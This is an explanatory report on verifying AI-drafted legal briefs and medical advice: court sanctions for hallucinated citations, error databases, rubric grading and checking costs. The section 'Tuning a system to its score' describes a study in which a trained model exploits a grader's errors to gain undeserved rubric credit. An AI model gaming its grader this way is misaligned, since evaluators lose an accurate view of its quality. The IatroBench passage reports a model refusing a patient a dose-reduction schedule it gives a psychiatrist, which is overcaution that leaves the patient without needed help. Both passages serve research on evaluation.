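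The case is weak evidence about how well AI checkers work, because the judge did not believe the lawyer's claim that the checkers had introduced the false citations. She found that AI had generated the fake cases and that he had never verified them. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his whole account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

His manual methods were also poor. When he could not open an unpublished case, he looked for other decisions that cited it. Failla accepted this as a useful part of research, but a citing decision shows only what another court thought the case said.

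A later brief by the same lawyer cited a nonexistent case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC", 44 F. Supp. 3d 1. Those numbers belong to a real decision about pet shops. To defend the citation, the lawyer sent the court a search result for a real case with nearly the same name, but that case had different numbers and concerned credit reporting. A person or program that searched for only the name or only the numbers could therefore have found a real case.

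The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk in a Louisiana case found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the model that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it. In May 2026 the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious of every other quotation in the draft, because a model that invents one has probably invented more.

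A larger team can fail because each member expects someone else to check. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, decided by an Illinois court in December 2025. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial brief, knowing that other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead counsel said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy required AI users to review the output meticulously, and several of its lawyers had published articles on the dangers of not doing so.

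Lead counsel argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was false. The plaintiffs then identified 14 places where a cited case did not support the brief's claim, and found more AI errors in two earlier filings. The court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and an individual lawyer to pay $10,000. A simple remedy would be to record who has read each case, so that nobody can assume a colleague did it.

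The person who signs a filing may have had no part in preparing it. Municipal Minute (2026) reports an immigration appeal in which a lawyer filed another lawyer's AI-written brief without reviewing it. About half the cited cases did not exist or had a false court label, and the brief also misstated testimony and the immigration judge's findings. To catch the misstated testimony, the lawyer would have had to compare the brief with the hearing record as well as read the cited cases. In Mississippi, a judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a case in 2026 and warned local counsel, who join a case because the main lawyer usually practises elsewhere, against acting as a "rubberstamp".

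### Opposing counsel

Opposing lawyers have to read the brief anyway, know the dispute, and can damage the other side's credibility by exposing a false citation. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases in a government lawyer's brief, and the court confirmed that he was right. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*, in which opposing counsel noticed invented citations in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it. That party reported the errors to the court and credited the opponent.

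The lawyer who exposed the false cases in *Flycatcher* represented another defendant who was also asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days after the brief that cited the false cases was filed, he emailed its author a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw it. After several days of evasive replies, he reported the errors to the court, citing his ethical obligations.

*Dec v. Mullin*, decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago in March 2026, shows that this check is weak on points both sides accept. An immigrant's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation in the brief's section on the standard of review, which is how closely the appeals court examines the earlier decision. The government's lawyers did not catch the errors. They agreed with the standard, so they had little to gain from looking up the cases. The judges wrote that the government's failure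 to notice "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than the mistakes themselves.

An opponent is therefore most likely to check citations on disputed points and look for errors that hurt its own case. In the invented brief, the government's lawyers would probably read the case on a hospital's duty to warn, hoping to show that it does not help the patient. They would have much less reason to challenge the mistaken concession that his appeal was late, since it helps their client.

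*Dec* does not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. But according to an *ABA Journal* report quoted by Currier (2026), more judges are expressing frustration with lawyers who did not make the errors as well as with those who did. A formal duty would unfairly make clients pay for checking their opponents' work, though courts can reduce this burden by making the lawyer at fault pay. In October 2026 Judge Failla awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false cases in *Flycatcher*. She reasoned, according to National Law Review (2026), that courts depend on lawyers to report such citations as the problem spreads. The *Noland* court refused to award fees to opposing lawyers who had not noticed the fabrications. Together the two rulings give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations, but they can recover money only if they find fabrications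 and the other lawyer can pay.

### Law clerks and judges

Judges have to check the authorities that affect their decision, since an invented case could otherwise become part of the law. They have less reason to open every case cited for an undisputed point, but sometimes they or their clerks do. The judges in *Dec* asked about the false citations at the oral hearing, and the Louisiana judge found the seven false quotations while reviewing an ordinary motion about evidence. This work takes time away from the dispute. The *Dec* court called tracking down the citations, seeking explanations and assessing the violation "a case within a case".

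Courts have also issued orders containing false citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a divorce order in which the trial judge had relied on nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. American judges often ask the winning side for a draft, and a judge who signs it without reading it is in the same position as a lawyer who signs a colleague's brief.

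Judges' staff also use AI. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, told a US senator that their staff members had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, in preparing orders that the judges later withdrew. Both said their offices had issued the orders before the usual review. Lawyers in the two cases had pointed out errors in the orders. The parties are the main check on a judge's order, but they see it only after it has taken effect, and a party without money for an appeal may be unable to do much about it.

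### Rules on certification and disclosure

Many courts have responded to false citations with rules or standing orders. A judge in the Southern District of New York allows ChatGPT but requires filers to certify that they have verified all cited sources. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That wording does not mention AI, so it also covers citations that a lawyer copies from an old brief.

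Other courts think Rule 11 is enough. NDNY-FCBA, an association of lawyers who practise in the federal courts of northern New York, notes that the Second Circuit found in *Park* that no special local rule was needed. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for all filings. The Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single law firm it had sanctioned.

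A certificate may remind a careful lawyer to check, and it makes it harder to plead ignorance afterwards, but it does not show that anyone has checked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* describes a New York lawyer who told the court under oath that she manually compared case names and citations with the original sources. The judge found this obviously false for the briefs in question, because a manual check would have exposed the invented cases at once. After the court first ordered her to explain herself, she filed a brief in another court with two more fabricated citations.

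Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI. In 2023 Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ordered lawyers to disclose it and to certify that they had verified each citation. Disclosure could help an opponent decide which briefs to check first, but it will be less useful if nearly every brief carries the same statement. It can also miss false citations, because a lawyer who didn't use AI has nothing to disclose. The lawyer in *Dec* said she had never used AI and had probably copied the passage from an earlier brief, and the judges found this plausible.

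Shay Elbaum has proposed that filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). Filers would then have to find each case, and opponents and clerks could read it. This would help most with decisions that free databases often lack. It would not stop every fabrication, since a filer can attach a fake opinion, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did when they answered the court's questions with copies of opinions that ChatGPT had written. A clerk would still need to confirm that a suspicious attachment came from a court.

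### What Charlotin's database can show

The most widely used record of these failures is a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began in 2025. It held 2,334 cases when the *ABA Journal* interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few decisions by judges whose alleged use of AI was never confirmed. Some courts only gave a warning, so an entry does not always mean that someone was punished.

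A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds that decision. The number of entries therefore depends on detection as well as on the number of errors. Suppose 1,000 filings contain invented cases in one quarter and 800 do in the next. If 40% of the first group and 50% of the second end up in the database, it shows 400 filings for each quarter. The database also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI.

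The database probably also understates the share of errors that misrepresent real cases, because these are harder to notice than fabricated cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by LawDistrict, a seller of legal documents, in which 53% of 3,609 recorded errors were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

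The number of new cases has recently fallen. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. That may be right, but the tests of free ChatGPT models described earlier did not show steady improvement. The number could also have fallen because errors became subtler or courts stopped discussing minor ones.

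Part of the decline may also disappear as he adds older decisions. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the 10 October version, so the total grew by 150 in about six weeks. At most 117 of the added cases can be fourth-quarter decisions, so at least 33 were older. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable because the quarter was not over and decisions take time to find.

Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem because he has found so few cases. In July 2025, when he had found 206, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). Both views could be correct, because even several times that many cases would be few compared with the number of lawsuits filed each year. A client whose lawyer files a brief containing hallucinations is harmed no less because such briefs are rare.

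### Whether sanctions deter

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from doing the same thing again. In *Flycatcher*, Judge Failla rejected milder measures because the lawyer had filed new false citations after one warning from a colleague and several from the court. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on its defence. The heaviest penalty therefore fell first on the client, the party least able to check the brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remedy would presumably be to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

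Financial penalties and disciplinary referrals have not stopped every repeat offender either. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes New York litigation in which a court imposed a $10,000 penalty for an improper lawsuit, referred the lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. More motions with invented citations followed, as did an AI-written brief opposing the next sanctions request. The court then awarded the other side $85,056. Another court had already sanctioned the partner who used ChatGPT in the Chicago case, over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations.

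These cases show that sanctions sometimes fail, but not how often, because lawyers who were fined once and then checked their citations do not appear in a second decision. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. The $5,000 penalty in *Mata* did not prevent that increase, but AI use spread over the same years, and the number might have grown faster without penalties. The quarterly figures have fallen recently, but this does not prove that harsher sanctions work, because the models also changed.

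The usual penalty is small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. That is about five hours' work at the $575 hourly rate the court accepted for the reporting lawyer in *Flycatcher*. If one false filing in 20 led to such a penalty, the expected cost per false filing would be $150, or about 16 minutes of that lawyer's time. The true chance is unknown, and discipline and a damaged reputation may do far more harm than the fine. But a lawyer who thinks only about the fine could easily decide that reading 60 cases is not worth the time. More frequent detection would change that calculation as much as larger fines would.

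Sanctions may be better at encouraging lawyers to admit and correct errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The lawyer in *Dec* apologised and received only a public admonishment. A quick admission also saves the court and the opponent from investigating. But the correction has to be complete. Vaquill describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers deleted invented cases but left the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees came to $110,204.38.

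### People without a lawyer

People representing themselves account for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. They also account for 64 of the 100 entries in a separate UK collection by the barrister Matthew Lee, which includes suspected and confirmed cases. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that such figures do not show which group makes errors more often. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes the American majority to the cost of legal help, which leaves most people dependent on free or cheap AI tools.

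Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, and the consequences vary widely. Charlotin records that a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint in 2023 and ordered the person to pay the other side's legal fees. That year, an Australian court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal but imposed no penalty for his fictitious authorities.

The judges in *Dec* wrote that checking is "easier now than ever" because lawyers can submit whole briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis. That is true for subscribers. Others can use CourtListener's free lookup, which has gaps, or visit a public law library, which may offer the commercial services at no charge during opening hours. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* complained that not everyone has access to these databases. Failla agreed but called this irrelevant to the lawyer's case, since other briefs in the lawsuit had already cited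 the decision he had in mind.

Self-represented people also have to check what the other side files. If they cannot open a case cited only by its Westlaw number, they cannot tell whether the opposing lawyer has described it fairly. Elbaum's proposal would help by requiring the lawyer to attach the case. It would also require self-represented people to find and attach copies of unpublished cases, though they could avoid this by citing only decisions they have been able to read in full. Failla gave the lawyer in *Flycatcher* a similar rule, that he should not have used a citation if he could not verify it.

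## Omissions, judgement and other errors that source checks cannot find

A lawyer could correct every citation in the invented brief and still lose the appeal, because the brief concedes that the client filed too late. A draft can have four kinds of problem even when every citation is real and every sentence matches its source. It may leave out something important, apply a true statement to the wrong patient or client, draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its facts, or give a single answer to a question that competent experts disagree on.

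### Missing facts and authorities

The invented discharge summary omits the radiologist's advice to rescan a spot on the patient's lung. If the spot is an early cancer, the family doctor may learn of it only when it causes symptoms. The brief omits a binding decision against the client. American ethics rules require lawyers to tell the court about such a decision if they know of it and the other side has not cited it, but a lawyer who relies on an AI draft may not know about it. The government's lawyers will probably find the decision because it helps their case, and the client's lawyer will then have to answer it at short notice.

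According to a 2026 *Law Gazette* article by Goodman, Alex Smith of the legal software company iManage thinks opponents will tend to catch invented citations in court, but AI mistakes in contracts will come to light only when something goes wrong.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often AI medical advice omits something important, and their results now include models tested in mid-2026. They adapted 100 cases from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models proposed actions for each case, both good and bad. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. An answer that left out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and the omission was severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

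Across 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

The 80% figure depends partly on how complete an answer is expected to be. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might add unprompted. The figures therefore describe the risk to a patient whose doctor treats the answer as a complete plan.

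The method works because the list of actions exists before anyone reads the answer. A physician could similarly have a second model list the actions a case calls for, then compare that list with the draft. When Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had models revise or combine one another's advice, the results improved only if a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work. This is somewhat better evidence for mixing models from different companies than the small differences in shared errors described earlier, although review by a different model may help even when both come from the same company.

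### True statements that do not fit the case

The ibuprofen advice in the discharge summary and the 30-day limit in the brief are both errors of this kind. Ibuprofen relieves knee pain and the limit is a real rule, but neither fits the person in the case.

David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract software company, said in a post quoted by Goodman that the harder review problem is a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the matter at hand. For example, a clause that limits a supplier's liability to the purchase price may be reasonable in a contract for office chairs. But a hospital that accepts it when buying ventilators could receive almost no compensation if they fail.

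A safe general recommendation can also be of little use to a particular patient. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests for this with 60 scenarios. In one, a patient has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The psychiatrist has retired, a new one has no appointment for six weeks, and the family doctor refuses to prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose.

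In all five graded answers to the patient, Claude Opus warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, some of which the patient had already tried, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule every time. On a scale where 4 is the worst omission, the answers to the patient averaged 2.0 and those to the psychiatrist 0.2. The scores do not establish which answer was safer, since even according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full reduction.

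### Conclusions that do not follow

Suppose a discharge summary said, "Blood cultures were negative, so the pneumonia was viral and antibiotics can stop." The laboratory report would confirm that the cultures were negative, but the conclusion does not follow, because most patients with bacterial pneumonia have negative blood cultures.

Suppose a brief cites a case in which a court found a hospital not liable because it had warned the patient. The brief describes the decision accurately, then argues that a hospital that gives no warning must be liable. The court did not decide that, and such a hospital might still not be liable, either because it had no duty to warn or because the patient would have chosen the same treatment anyway. A checker that splits text into atomic claims can miss this kind of error because the error is in the inference from one claim to another.

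*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in medicine. Eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, read notes on 30 invented patients and put each in one of three risk categories under European guidelines. For 20 patients, the category depends on SCORE2, a published formula that estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol.

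The models extracted these facts almost perfectly, but the best of them, GPT-4o, chose the right category only 67% of the time. Some models contradicted themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its own risk percentage in just 15 of 40 answers. When the researchers put the models' extracted values into the formula, agreement with the expert categories rose from a weighted kappa of 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90. (Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.)

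The prompt did not include the formula, so models with access to a calculator should do much better. Where a published rule determines the conclusion, an auditor can likewise have a program recompute it from the facts, but no formula determines whether a hospital is liable.

### When experts disagree

The reference standard is weaker when reviewers judge completeness instead of accuracy. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 400 questions about eye problems, taken from YouTube comments. Two other models judged the answers, and a third decided when they disagreed. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee then rated 640 of the answers by the same criteria.

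| Raters compared | Kappa for accuracy | Kappa for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models and specialist | 0.788 | 0.436 |
| Judge models and trainee | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| Specialist and trainee | 0.664 | 0.572 |

The specialist had also written the reference answers that the judge models used, which may explain why the models agreed with the specialist on accuracy more closely than the trainee did. The models did not agree more closely than the trainee on completeness. The researchers also chose a sample in which the judge models had rated about half of the answers inaccurate, so the kappas may differ for ordinary answers.

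Bulla and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it dealt with every medical question the person had explicitly asked, even if it omitted a danger the person didn't know about. Agreement would probably be lower still under a broader definition that required answers to mention such dangers.

Clinicians can disagree even when a question has a right answer. In the cardiovascular study, eight clinicians also classified the 30 patients, and their agreement with the expert committee ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. Yet the committee's three cardiologists had agreed on 27 of the 30 patients before any discussion, and the formula reproduced most of their categories. The spread among the eight clinicians therefore mainly shows how unevenly they applied the guideline. If a hospital used a single clinician's opinion as its reference standard, that standard could be anywhere from nearly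 worthless to nearly perfect, depending on the clinician.

Other disagreements are harder to resolve. *AI Consilium* cites research on second medical opinions in which researchers could not always establish objectively which of two doctors was right. For such a question, an auditor cannot mark the draft as correct, but can check whether it mentions the disagreement among experts and describes the main alternative. In law, this check suits a memo advising a client better than a brief. If appeals courts have split on a question, the client needs to know both positions, but a brief can argue for one as long as it does not conceal binding authority.

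### Scoring answers against physicians' criteria

Rubrics are meant to assess substance more directly than source checks do. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points for each. HealthBench, the model-graded test mentioned earlier, has a separate rubric for each medical conversation. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians and released it in 2025.

For the woman who wants to resume ibuprofen, a rubric might give 10 points for warning about bleeding, 8 for mentioning her kidneys, 7 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 5 for clear language. An answer that does everything except mention her kidneys would score 22 out of 30, or 73%. Unlike a source check, the rubric detects the omission, but anyone who sees only the total could think the answer is decent.

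Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who applied the same criterion to the same answer did not all agree. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The observed disagreement therefore gives a kappa slightly under 0.4.

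Differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of this disagreement, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the patient's question was ambiguous or lacked context as when it was clear. Medical uncertainty itself made no measurable difference. Clearer test questions would probably reduce disagreement somewhat, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

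Successors to HealthBench change the rubric in different ways. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that covers too few of them. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians chose its criteria and weights without stating the evidence for them. It generates its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the reason for each criterion easier to check but may make grading less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a general test in which judges were about 27% more accurate with criteria written by experts than with criteria written by models.

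All these rubrics measure whether an answer contains items that somebody listed beforehand. They can miss a dangerous sentence that nobody anticipated, and the scores do not measure what a patient or physician would do after reading the answer.

### Blind grading of legal work

In law, the closest method is to have experts grade documents without knowing whether the writer used AI. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. AI made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

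Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a second trial with newer tools, described in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Law students completed six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but more hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

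A blind grade measures how good a document looks to a reader who knows the law. The grading involves no opponent who searches for missing authorities and no judge who rules on the argument. Both trials also tested students, and the models they used are now old. *ExecRubrics* (2026) mentions PRBench, which applies expert-written rubrics to professional work, including law. Rubrics make grading more consistent, but graders still judge only the text.

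Real outcomes are hard to use for checking AI outputs in law. A good brief can lose because the facts favor the other side, and most contracts never end up in court. Goodman notes that there are no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI because the material is confidential.

### What happens to patients

Trials with physicians are closer to medical practice than scoring an AI's answers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 American physicians each write plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians' plans scored higher with AI. However, the physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own. The experiment still only scored written plans against a rubric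 and did not involve treating patients.

A good answer may also fail to help the person who reads it. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which language models on their own identified the medical condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used them did no better than a control group.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a program based on an OpenAI model that warns clinicians of possible errors during a visit. They compared visits where clinicians had the program with visits where they did not, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed visits afterwards found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, but patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI took part in the study, so independent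 confirmation would be valuable.

The error counts are a proxy because reviewers judged the care from the records, and the program may also have improved how clinicians wrote those records. Patients' recovery matters more, but an improvement is hard to detect because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. If 4% of patients did not recover and better advice reduced this to 3.5%, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outcome trials can show whether a system helps on average, but they can't be used to check one patient's discharge summary.

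### Tuning a system to its score

A score that tracks quality reasonably well can stop doing so once developers train systems to raise it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding answers that a grader model judged to meet more criteria. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three leading models marked the same answers separately, and its marks were not used in training.

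Before training, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its judgements, according to the panel's majority. As training went on, the model being trained gained credit for criteria it had not met before. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The error rate measured before training was therefore a poor guide to the errors afterwards, because training favours answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. With the stronger grader, the share of new credits rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

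HealthBench, the researchers' outside test, showed the same difference. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved at first but later lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. The graders' most common mistake was accepting answers that met only half of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required an answer to advise against ibuprofen and explain the bleeding risk, the grader would accept the advice alone. The graders also often accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required point, much as the models in Verma's test accepted the wrong page of the right case.

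A better grader solved only part of the problem. Strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics that mostly reward including information encourage long answers with many claims. All the judges were language models, so the comparison would be worth repeating with physicians.

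Answer length can change a ranking even without deliberate tuning. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, after deducting 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. KMed-31B, a medical model, averaged about 4,100 characters per answer and scored 25.3 after the adjustment, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 and scored 41.2. Reversing the adjustment gives about 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so which model ranks higher depends on whether scores are adjusted for length.

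Longer answers may deserve some of their extra points. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models scored higher when asked for detailed answers, and the researchers note that this request changed the answers' content as well as their length. Asking which of two answers is better does not avoid the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were longer, and that preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria most important for safety.

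Developers can also tune a system to the length penalty. HealthBench Professional, whose design *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, has 525 questions from clinicians and takes off 2.94 points per 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. *MDIA* (2026) shortened its diagnostic system's average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which by itself reduces the penalty from about 7.0 points to 2.3. Tuning to a score does less harm when the score rewards something readers also want. A busy physician may well prefer these shorter answers, because the developers told the system to cut filler but keep doses and warning signs.

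### What rubric scores and formal errors reveal

Good evidence supports rubric grading. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In the NOHARM study, the automatic grader's kappa with physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. Agreement may have been much higher than in HealthBench because the task was fairly concrete: deciding whether an answer recommended a particular action.

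An AI judge's agreement with experts doesn't show that the rubric they share measures the right thing. Gringras had Gemini 3 Flash score omissions with a simple rubric and Claude Opus 4.6 score them with a more detailed procedure. In 477 of the 551 answers where Claude found a harmful omission, Gemini found none. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as closely as with each other, or more closely, so testing only that agreement would have revealed no problem. Gringras attributes the gap between the judges to the rubric, which limits the omission score to 1 out of 4 when an answer refuses to help but refers the patient to someone who can. The gap does not prove that Claude's scores were right, and the scenarios were designed to make caution harmful.

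A formal error can also point to others, because errors tend to cluster, as they did in the SourceCheckup test and in the Chicago Housing Authority brief. Goodman describes a similar English case from 2026, *Cork v Smith*. A judge queried a citation from the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the junior lawyer replied with another inaccurate explanation written by AI. The lawyers responsible for the case had not known that the junior was using AI, and the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations.

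Such cases support a policy of reading the whole draft closely after finding one false citation. They do not show how strongly false citations predict other errors, because courts rarely investigate briefs whose citations look fine. In the second trial with law students, o1-preview increased both the depth of the analysis and the number of hallucinations, which is evidence against such a link. A clean list of citations will also become weaker evidence of care as programs get better at removing false citations without improving the argument.

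A brief with false citations can still be right about the law. In *Dec v. Mullin*, both sides accepted the standard of review, which did not depend on the invented cases. A court can find the correct authorities itself, though it has no duty to fix a careless lawyer's argument. After a default judgment like the one in *Flycatcher*, nobody finds out whether the client's defence was sound.

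## What checking costs and how checks combine

Judging whether a draft's advice or argument is sound takes an expert's time, and few hospitals or law firms can afford to have experts closely read everything a model writes. Whether a check is worth paying for depends on its cost and on how many errors it catches that the other checks miss.

### The cost of one check

The main cost is usually time per item, such as ten minutes for a lawyer to read a cited page in context. Some checks also need paid access to data, such as a commercial case database. Someone has to clear the false alarms, and the document may have to wait. Altogether,

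cost of a check = items × time per item + data access + false alarms × time to clear each + delay.

With an automated check, false alarms often take the most time. In the earlier example of a brief with 60 page citations, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would wrongly flag about eight. At ten minutes each, a lawyer would spend 80 minutes confirming that those citations were correct, and another 25 minutes on the two or three real errors. Reading all 60 pages would take ten hours.

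Delay does no harm if nobody is waiting. A program can check discharge summaries overnight, but if a summary waits two days for a second physician to review it, the patient may see the family doctor before the summary arrives.

### When an AI draft saves time

An AI draft is cheaper than unaided work if

g + v + r + e₁ < w + e₂,

where g is the cost of obtaining the draft, v of checking it and r of correcting it, and w is the cost of writing the document unaided, including the checks the writer would have made anyway. The last terms, e₁ and e₂, are the expected costs of the errors that remain in each version.

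If an organisation leaves errors out of its calculations, the best policy will appear to be not checking at all. Suppose AI drafts save four minutes per discharge summary but let through one extra serious error in every 1,000. The hospital then saves about 67 hours of physicians' time for each extra error, and has to decide whether the time saved justifies the error. A hospital that records only the time saved would not know it had this decision to make. Williams notes a similar problem with acceptance rates. If reviewers accept most drafts unchanged, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient.

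### Whether verification cancels the gain for lawyers

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI in legal practice will often be negligible, because gains in efficiency bring a correspondingly greater need for manual checking. He reasons that lawyers have strict duties of accuracy, while models have no built-in link to the facts and do not show how they reach an answer. He calls his claim about net value a hypothesis in a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

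Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of research that would take a lawyer ten hours without AI. A model does it immediately but cites 25 cases, and the lawyer must confirm that each one exists and supports the claim. The article suggests this could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes per case.

The time an AI draft saves depends on how the lawyer spent the original ten hours. A lawyer who finds cases by reading them has already done most of the checking. If reading cases took six of the ten hours, an AI draft can save at most the other four, because the lawyer still has to read the cases to check the draft. That is still a saving, though a smaller one than vendors might suggest. A faster model doesn't change the time needed to read 25 cases, so checking need not grow with the efficiency gain.

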